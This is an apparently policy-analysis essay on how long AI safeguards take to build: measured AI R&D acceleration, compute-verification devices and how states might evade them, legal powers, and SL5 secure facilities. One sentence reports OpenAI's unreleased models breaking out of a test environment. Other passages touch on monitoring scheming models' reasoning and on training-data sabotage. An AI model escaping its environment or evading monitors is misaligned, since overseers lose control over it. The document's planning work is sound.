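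METR then sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks to study internal data and interview employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may be too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry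 over to messier work.

The August and November findings could both be right, because outsiders can normally test only released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's internal models don't fit that pattern. Readers have to take some of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models two weeks later and concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

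Capability levels are awkward deadlines for a planner, because AI can pass one before anybody agrees that it has. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks the company already has. METR's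 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The preparation phase ends when labour triples, which is also a different threshold from doubling the pace of progress. Research needs computing power as well as labour, and Kwa's model raises labour to a power of at most 0.35. With the same computing power, tripling labour would multiply research output by at most 3^0.35, or about 1.5. If that is right, and AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, the preparation phase may be over there. If labour matters more than the model assumes, some of the phase may remain.

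### How a fast takeoff squeezes the later deadlines

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from automating its own development to far surpassing people. A faster takeoff shortens both the time before the first deadline and the time between deadlines.

Kwa's model allows a rough estimate of the mitigation phase. Automating a fraction *f* of research tasks multiplies labour by 1 / (1 − *f*), so the phase begins at *f* = 2/3, where labour has tripled. If it ends at 99 per cent, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks rises from 2 to 99 during the phase, a factor of 49.5. In the model, this requires effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow by a factor of 49.5^*k*, where Kwa places *k* between 1.5 and 4.2. The midpoint, 2.85, gives growth of nearly 70,000 times.

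In the model, algorithmic efficiency grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold at the start of 2026, or 13-fold combined. If that rate held, the mitigation phase would last about 4.3 years. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grew 25-fold a year, the phase would last 2.7 years. At five times the original pace, it would last 1.2 years. The calculation keeps computing power growing at the same rate because chips and data centres take time to build.

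Many safeguards won't speed up to match. AI labour may finish some of them sooner, but an outside review that still takes six months would take up two fifths of a 1.2-year phase, compared with about a ninth of a 4.3-year one. The company's lead may shrink too. If its rivals speed up equally, they would need three months to close a capability gap that used to take them six.

The speed of takeoff is at least as uncertain as its start date. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the present acceleration compounds, and calls this the naive extrapolation. IFP thinks full automation might only keep the current trend going, for instance because data runs short. In the AI Futures Project's update, one author gave a quarter of the simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months to allow for hidden steps that must happen in sequence. It is best to date each later deadline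 by its distance from the one before, because if takeoff starts early, they all come sooner and many safeguards can be late together.

### A rule for planning with a distribution of dates

Some safeguards can wait for a signal. IFP proposes that policymakers set thresholds for automated AI R&D in advance. If AI crossed one, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three possible signals: how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A signal comes early enough only if it leaves time to put the safeguard in place before it is needed. With six months' warning, a company may be able to introduce new monitoring, but it can't finish a building that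 takes three years to construct.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would instead delay the capability until the safeguard is ready. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal, under which each company would commit not to cross a set limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could make a model much more capable in that stage without getting closer to a limit on loss.

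Without such a commitment, a safeguard that takes longer than the warning has to start on the strength of a forecast. A planner who aims for the median date will be late half the time, which is acceptable only if being late costs no more than being early. Suppose that each month a safeguard stands ready before anyone needs it costs *E*, and each month that it is overdue costs *L*. The best target date is the one for which

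P(the capability arrives before the target date) = *E* / (*E* + *L*).

A planner should set the date for each safeguard at the point where the expected saving from waiting one more month equals the expected harm. If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, that date is the one that leaves a 10 per cent chance of being late. The chance should be much smaller where the harm is permanent, as with stolen weights. If the chance of an Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 is 60 per cent, as forecast, a company that aims to be ready in that month accepts a 60 per cent chance of being late. That makes sense only if being a month early is 1.5 times as bad as being a month late.

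Finishing a safeguard early wastes little if the safeguard has other uses. IFP recommends favouring policies that would be useful even if automated AI R&D proved unlikely, and for those the formula gives a target close to the earliest credible date. The latest start date is the target date minus a cautious estimate of how long the work will take. If that start date has passed, the work is still worth starting because the capability may arrive later than the target date, but the planner also needs a substitute in case it doesn't.

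## Verification and legal powers before an enforceable international limit

Verification has to work on the day an agreement takes effect, so the latest date to start building it depends on how long that takes. First, negotiators specify a rule, engineers design devices to check compliance, and testers try to defeat the devices. Factories then make the devices in quantity, technicians install them in data centres, and governments bring the agreement into force. Published estimates range from a few weeks to five years, largely because they cover different parts of this sequence.

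### Specifying the rule

A rule must be precise enough for an instrument to check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds such instruments, suggests three possible rules. They could require that certain chips only run existing models (inference) and not train new ones, that the model in use has passed agreed tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo wants governments and AI companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check several rules and others only one.

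The United States and China have not yet agreed to anything on AI that an engineer could design a device to check. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Within days, the American president turned down calls to cooperate with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

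Engineers can start designing a verification device before negotiators choose a rule if the device is general enough. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes capturing evidence that identifies every piece of work a data centre does. Auditors could then check that evidence against whatever rule the negotiators eventually choose. This generality makes the engineering harder, and Cankaya asks readers whether the proposal attempts too much.

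A rule can also be easy to check and still fail at its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that inspectors might confirm that a training run stayed below a computing limit without anyone knowing whether the limit keeps the resulting model safe. Verification devices will not speed up the separate work of choosing a rule that keeps models safe.

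### How the tools work

Baker and colleagues break verification into four questions. Did the declared models and outputs come from the declared process? Do those models have the required properties? Are known data centres doing anything undeclared? Is anyone hiding data centres or large collections of chips? They describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle answer all four.

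| Layer | How it works | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a signed record of what it runs | Current chips probably can't withstand a hostile state |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Analysis methods are incomplete, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted chips re-run samples of work | Needs tests for faked records, tamper-proof cases and trusted computers |
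| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready, but depends on who knows and who is willing to talk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, but staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Features inside the chip would reveal the most. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then log everything the chip does. Confidential computing lets one party run an agreed test on another's model without seeing the model. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial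 models, but isn't confident it would withstand a serious American or Chinese attempt to break it.

Baker and colleagues give several reasons for that caution. Researchers working alone on small budgets have broken the security features of leading hardware companies, and manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The inspecting country would still have to trust the company that designed the replacements, which might be from the rival country.

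Network taps avoid much of this problem because they are separate, simpler devices that technicians can add to existing data centres. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), the taps sit on every data cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspecting country receives the fingerprints, while the owner keeps the data. An auditor can later pick some fingerprints at random and require the owner to put the matching data into a secure facility, which checks it and releases only an agreed result, such as "no violation".

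Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at a data centre's outer boundary would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre. Traffic between the chips inside is far heavier, so Cankaya expects taps on it to arrive in phases. Some of the equipment that carries this traffic is packaged with the AI chip, which is why Baker and colleagues think a complete set of taps would require new hardware.

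The secure facility can check a record by running the same work again and comparing the results. It needs to repeat very little. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and a cheat secretly uses 1,000 of them for a month of 720 hours. The cheat then has to falsify the records for 720,000 chip-hours. If the auditor re-runs a random fraction *p* of all chip-hours, the chance of missing every one of the *n* false records is

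(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at one in 100,000 and *n* at 720,000, this is about 0.0007. The auditor would re-run 720 of the month's 72 million chip-hours, the amount one chip runs in a month.

The calculation assumes that a false record always fails the check. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat may be able to construct false records that pass, and that existing tests don't rule this out. Sampling also can't find work that left no record. Analog sensors help because undeclared work still uses power. The auditor estimates the total power the declared work should have taken and investigates any excess.

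Power readings are imprecise, so a country could disguise training as inference. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20 per cent. A country could slow its training to 20 per cent to match, and the run would take only twice as long. One remedy is to let inspectors see the code briefly, record the power use of each permitted kind of work, and compare later readings with those records. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years. The inspectors would learn valuable secrets, so they might have to live on site for a time with limited contact with home.

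Experts disagree about whether re-running work requires a data centre that both countries trust. Scher and Thiergart list one among the items that need an early start, because proving that nobody has tampered with any of its chips could take years of joint work. In Cankaya's design, each country relies on its own simple processors instead of mutually trusted chips, the computers that see secret data have no outside connection, and guards from both sides watch the building. If this design holds up under attack, the countries would not need to establish a trusted data centre, which is one of the longest steps in the plan.

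### Attacking, making and installing the devices

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of these answers have not been built or stress-tested. Until they are, Baker and colleagues expect that the chip features, taps and sensors can be bypassed. Testing is hard to schedule because engineers must revise the design after each successful attack, and nobody knows how many rounds they will need. A government could order the devices before testing ends, but might then have to recall them from data centres in two countries.

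The inspecting country does have one advantage because, as Cankaya notes, a country secretly breaking an agreement must avoid detection every time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. But the cheating country can practise evading detection on copies of the equipment at home, where failures have no consequences.

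Tests also have to measure how often the system wrongly flags honest operators. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest workload in a million produced a mismatch, such as from a hardware fault, inspectors would face at least one false alarm a day. A cheating country could then dismiss a real detection as another malfunction. The two sides need to know the normal error rate and agree on how to investigate a mismatch before the system goes live.

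The number of devices depends on how much cheating the parties can tolerate. For narrow margins of error, Baker and colleagues estimate that every AI chip in a data centre might need its own sensor or tap, which means making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would take far fewer but miss more undeclared work. Governments can therefore shorten manufacture and installation by accepting more uncertainty, as long as any computing that goes unnoticed is too small to matter. The amount that can safely go unnoticed shrinks each year as training becomes more efficient, so a system that is precise enough at first may later need replacing.

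Detection also has to be quick. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model have provided information but no warning. An audit that samples last year's records could meet every technical requirement and still come too late.

### Comparing the published lead times

| Source | What the estimate covers | Duration |
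|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Secure processors and tamper-proof cases added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | New, more secure AI chips, including the time for them to fill the stock | 2–5 years |
| Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A | Getting the monitoring technology for audited data centres ready | 1–2 years |
| Harack, 2025 report | Verifying rules on AI development and use in data centres | "Within a few years", given serious effort |
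| Cankaya | Deploying a system built from existing parts | Weeks or months, as a design target |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten's estimate covers only the time until the technology is ready, and Plan A's governments must still install it. For one device that would prove a chip's location, Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and another year for mass production and installation. Adding that year to the Plan A estimate gives two to three years, the same as their total for the device. One year, the low end of their 1–3 year range, therefore looks too short for a full rollout.

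Cankaya's estimate of weeks or months is for deployment once a tested design and willing suppliers exist, so it compares best with Scher and Thiergart's final year. New chips take longest because factories must first produce the new design and then make enough to outnumber the old chips.

The 2025 report led by Harack covers more than the others. One of its schemes needs special-purpose hardware in the monitored data centres and also a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The report classifies rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort, but this doesn't establish how much sooner than five years "a few" years might be.

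All these estimates count from the start of a well-supported project, so they don't get shorter as time passes. The Oxford report appeared in July 2025, and in April 2026 Harack, writing alone, still expected a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. If governments started in earnest in January 2027, a project of two to three years would finish between January 2029 and January 2030. In Plan A's scenario, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029.

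### A field of about fifty people

IFP reports that, by one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes a small group of engineers. Amodo dates the field to a 2020 paper, published a month before the release of GPT-3, in which researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called for applying existing work in computer security and cryptography to AI.

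Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the equipment, controls the test plan, and publishes its failures as well as its successes. These pilots can show whether a mechanism works at all, but not how it would perform across a site with 100,000 chips or whether a supplier could deliver the parts in time.

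Money and equipment also limit the work. According to IFP, an advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack-scale system more than $3 million. A good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. Few companies would pay for this, since most of the technology has no obvious customer until governments want an agreement. Cankaya adds that researchers lack a shared idea of what they are trying to build, which makes it harder to hire and raise funds.

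On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter telling the government that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the United States to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and stressed that they were asking governments to prepare, rather than to slow development now. The total later passed 1,300, about 26 times the estimated number of people working on the problem.

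In response to the letter, IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would decide which claims to verify and by when, pay engineers, provide shared hardware for testing and eventually coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. It would also run a contest in which teams with small clusters make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching other teams that do. No organisation currently has the job of making sure the technology is ready if governments need it soon, so the consortium could save time without inventing anything, by settling the order of the work and starting the slow items first.

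### Starting without the devices

Governments could begin sooner by using inspectors instead of instruments. Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could visit declared data centres immediately, and that a register of who owns which chips would take less than a year. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. The obstacle is that governments would have to let foreign officials into some of their most valuable buildings.

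Whistleblowing doesn't need new technology either. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that a government can't easily silence them. Inspectors would also show employees some of their employer's declarations in confidence. A large AI project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A determined violator could use a much smaller group under close surveillance, and would need even fewer people once AI did most of the research. Whistleblowing therefore becomes a weaker substitute as automated AI R&D advances, which is when governments may need it most.

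Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other country's consent. IFP expects them to play a large part if governments strike a deal before better verification tools exist, and recommends that American agencies start locating foreign computing power now. Intelligence is hard to share, though, because showing how an agency learned something may destroy its source, and a third country may have little reason to believe an accusation without proof.

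The substitutes also change what governments can agree on. Inspectors can confirm a general halt, as in the first year of Plan A, but verifying a limit that permits some kinds of AI development and forbids others requires the new devices. Without them, IFP warns, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Because a halt would mean losing far more business and research, governments that would accept a narrow limit might refuse a halt.

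Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips, for example 128 at a time, which could let people keep using existing text models during a halt to training. Text going to and from users would fit through the connection, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training would not. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to read any code. The limit might also block video and image generation. Inspectors would have to keep revising it, because researchers could find ways to train with less communication.

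### What the test ban and the germ-weapons treaty suggest

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

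The two governments reached an agreement quickly by limiting it to what they could already verify. The US Defense Department's research agency had already started Project Vela, a programme to detect nuclear explosions, in 1959. Its first pair of satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect. If officials had waited for a signed treaty before funding Vela, the satellites would have arrived years late. IFP cites Vela as the model for a government programme on AI verification.

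Limits on underground tests, which the negotiators had left out, took much longer. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting these tests to 150 kilotons, but it didn't enter into force until 1990, after scientists had measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 and diplomats had agreed on stronger checks. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on methods for verifying the full test ban that countries signed in 1996. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, but warns that there aren't two decades to do this work for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and British authors, makes a start by exploring what the United States and China could verify together.

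Governments can also sign a treaty without any means of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 with no system of inspections and still has none. It took effect in 1975, so verification was clearly not a hard dependency for signing it. But the treaty didn't prevent the Soviet Union, one of the countries responsible for it, from running a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Later talks on adding inspections broke down over issues including commercial secrets and biological defence research. Daley adds that the technology made agreement harder, because a fermenter that produces beer or vaccines can also produce a weapon.

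The American government could accept an unverified ban on biological weapons partly because it had already given them up in 1969 and didn't think it needed them to deter others. A country that believed a rival could gain a permanent advantage from secret AI development would be taking a much greater risk. Large training runs are easier to detect than fermenters because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. But the same data centre can do both civilian and military work, so Daley places AI somewhere between missiles and biological weapons in how easily it can be verified. An AI agreement could follow the example of the 1963 test ban and begin with the largest training runs, leaving out smaller runs and the use of finished models until verification tools improve. How much this would improve safety depends on how dangerous the excluded activities are.

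### Legal authority as a parallel chain

Before an American president can promise Chinese inspectors access to a private company's data centre, the government needs legal power to admit them, demand records and punish a company that refuses. Establishing these powers doesn't depend on the devices, so work on both can proceed at the same time, and the limit becomes enforceable when the slower of the two is finished. A government can start domestic enforcement without the devices. IFP thinks this may be feasible today, because companies have reason to fear legal action.

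Passing a law can take longer than building the hardware. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, five years and three months after it proposed the Act. It can now evaluate the models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

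The original 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, as these systems became prominent. A planner who dated the start of work on regulating powerful AI to that proposal would have counted time that lawmakers spent mostly on other problems.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. According to the newsletter Transformer's December 2026 survey of the competing bills, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, those measures would begin on 1 January 2029. That would be faster than the European timetable, but the 18 months don't include the time needed to introduce and pass the bill.

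A new legal power takes time to put into use because the agency responsible must first complete a series of steps. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes another bill, GAAIA, that would require AI developers to hire licensed outside auditors. CAISI would have to write the licensing rules and approve the auditors before they could begin examining companies. IFP recommends that CAISI grow to 184 staff with a budget of at least $84 million a year, and considers even this a minimum for managing a response to automated AI research. CAISI can start hiring before a new law passes if Congress provides the money sooner.

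Existing powers offer a partial substitute, since officials can evidently stop a product quickly without waiting for Congress. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and Fortune reports that the government also forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Pacing automated AI R&D is harder, because companies use their newest models for research before releasing them. IFP finds that even the recent AI safety laws in California and New York would not have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its unreleased models broke out of a test environment.

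A crisis could greatly speed up the legal work, but it wouldn't give inspectors instruments they lack. Within 17 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to act against terrorist financing, and within 45 days the United States enacted the Patriot Act. Baker and colleagues cite the response to those attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that severe threats can produce quick cooperation, even between rivals. But when the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963, less than a year after the missile crisis, negotiators still couldn't agree on how to inspect underground tests.

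Legislators could also grant the powers now and set the technical limits later, once negotiators know what they want to enforce. This would take the start-up period off the critical path, but at the risk of giving officials broad authority over AI companies before anyone had defined its purpose. IFP wants early measures that don't create a regulator likely to be misused, and the duties it asks Congress to place on AI developers concern transparency: disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection. These would give the government better information, but it would need another law to impose a limit.

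## Secure facilities before sensitive research

Secure facilities take years to build, and they have to be ready before the research inside them produces anything worth stealing. An international limit binds the governments that sign it and the companies they control, but it would not stop a thief from running a stolen copy of a powerful model somewhere inspectors don't know about.

### What a thief could take

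The most obvious target is a model's weights. RAND treats them as an AI company's crown jewels, because one set of files holds the results of all its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, points out that a thief can run the copied model and strip out its safety training. The task force is a nonprofit effort in which AI companies, data-centre operators and government security specialists work out how to reach SL5.

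Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites evidence that each year between 2012 and 2023, such insights roughly tripled what language model developers could get from the same computing power. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of unpublished methods would help a thief about as much as tripling their stock of chips. The methods would also carry over to later models. The thief would still need chips and engineers to use the methods, whereas stolen weights work immediately.

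Insights are much harder to guard than model weights. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, but an important idea may fit in a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through a conversation at a party.

Some research results are hazardous no matter who holds them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that cheap ways of improving a finished model could let small groups add dangerous capabilities to models that anyone can download. Once such a method is public, a company cannot recall it.

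Most stolen models lose value as newer ones overtake them, and improving security after a theft still protects the next model. But if the stolen model can automate AI research, the thief can use it to develop successors. An attacker may also prefer sabotage to theft, such as by corrupting training data. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply as automated AI R&D approaches, even between countries that are equally advanced and have little to steal from each other.

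### Five levels of attacker

RAND's scale assigns a company a security level (SL) based on the strongest attacker it could probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 stops professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should defeat most routine operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 should defeat those states' highest-priority operations.

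In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were completing SL2 or moving into SL3. Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan sets SL4 as the minimum. Existing security standards offer companies limited help in reaching it. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most common ones were not designed for AI training, and US government standards institute NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was still a first public draft in July.

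### What SL5 requires

In March 2026 the task force published a preliminary standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. It is meant for a company close to fully automating AI R&D. By then, Thiergart and colleagues argue, much of a model's value comes from the research it does inside the company, so the company can cut the model off from the internet and still keep that value.

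The company does its most sensitive work on an isolated network. Within that network, the model's weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility. Training the model, running it and studying its internal workings require direct access to the weights, so they happen in an enclave, where only tested and signed code may run. Experiments the model designs run outside the enclave but still on the isolated network.

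Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the limit is 100,000 bits per second, copying the weights out would take about two and a half years. The same connection could carry about 3,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, enough for about 60 AI researchers writing 50 tokens per second each. A company with thousands of AI researchers would have to keep most of their output inside the enclave.

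The standard suggests saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Hobbhahn's main defence against scheming is to monitor that reasoning, so the monitor would have to run inside the enclave too. A company that planned the enclave before the monitoring might not leave room for the monitor.

The building rules come from American facilities for classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, and paired doors admit only authorised staff. Wireless devices are forbidden. The AI chips must block access by their host computers, encrypt what they send to each other and resist physical tampering. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

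### The chain and its long-lead items

| Step | Waits for | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | Nothing | Deciding which attackers and thefts to guard against |
| 2. Facility design | Step 1 | Fitting shielding and separate zones into the plans |
| 3. Site and power | Outline of step 2 | Getting enough electricity |
| 4. Hardware procurement | Step 1 | Designing security into new chips |
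| 5. Staff vetting | Step 1 | Background checks, and limits on what a private company may ask |
| 6. Construction | Steps 2 and 3 | Building work and power equipment |
| 7. Hostile testing | Steps 4 and 6 | Rework after each successful attack |
| 8. Moving work in | Steps 5 and 7 | Transferring weights, code and staff routines |

How much a company has to build depends on its threat model. A company that only wants to protect weights and encryption keys has to follow fewer of the building rules than one that also wants to stop sabotage, escaping AI systems and leaks of ideas. If it changes its threat model after construction, it might have to rebuild.

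Thiergart and colleagues limited the standard's first version to long-lead items because a company can't add them at short notice. Radio shielding, for instance, has to be built into the structure. Chip makers have to include security features before "tapeout", when a finished design goes to the factory. Memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host's main processor, but SL5 requires the AI chip to control it. A customer who asks for a change after a chip goes on sale has to wait for a later design. The task force doesn't yet know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

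Staff can be vetted while the facility is being built, but vetting may take at least as long. Thiergart considers American government clearances too slow for the AI industry, which also relies on many irreplaceable foreign engineers. The standard's private alternative uses a long disclosure form, interviews for the upper tiers and new checks every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that this would stop a determined state. If it doesn't, companies may need classified contracts or a new law, and vetting would then depend on the government's timetable.

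Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models data-centre economics and finds that the time it takes to get power matters most in where companies build. It would therefore be hard to persuade a company in a race to choose an easily defended site with a slow grid connection.

A rival state could lengthen the schedule by delaying equipment. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* expects deliveries of Chinese-made generators and transformers to slow "mysteriously" as China diverts them to its own data centres. Buying early would reduce this risk, but parts from a rival may also contain backdoors. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, recommends moving production of the key components to more trusted countries, which would add another slow step.

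The task force wants leading AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months for activation. Both figures assume the company has already done the long-lead work. Without a building, suitable chips or vetted staff, a company would be years away from SL5, however much it spent in those six months.

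Protection against sabotage also depends on an unsolved research problem. Attackers can hide harmful material in the data that a model learns from or reads, and existing detectors can't reliably catch sophisticated attacks. The standard tells companies to hold outside data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues accept that full protection would need a research breakthrough, so planners can't put a date for it in a construction schedule.

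### A three-year sprint and the construction record

A national programme could run many of these steps at once. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) proposes a two-to-three-year programme led by the White House. It would cover software, hardware, staff and facilities, and government hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter to test them.

Nevo proposes three facility projects in sequence. The first is a feasibility study, which would also check whether any existing buildings could be adapted. The second is a small prototype that can run models but not do their main training. The third is a full-scale site costing tens of billions of dollars, which the government would own and operate in partnership with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. The prototype would expose design problems before the expensive construction began. It could also protect a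 model in an emergency if the model's importance became clear only after training.

Epoch AI's data on large American data centres provide a check on the building step. Epoch uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date the first visible work at each site and the first sign that it is operating. Its range for this interval is just over a year to about 3.6 years, as reported in GlobeSt's property-news article *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* allows one to two years for a $3 billion data centre, and two to three years for a $10 billion to $30 billion one, which may need its own power plant. By November 2026, developers were taking the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

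These are ordinary commercial data centres, without shielded rooms or specially secured chips. The measured time also excludes design work before the ground is cleared and any hostile testing after the power is turned on. For an SL5 facility, the figures are better read as a minimum for one step than as an estimate of the whole project's duration.

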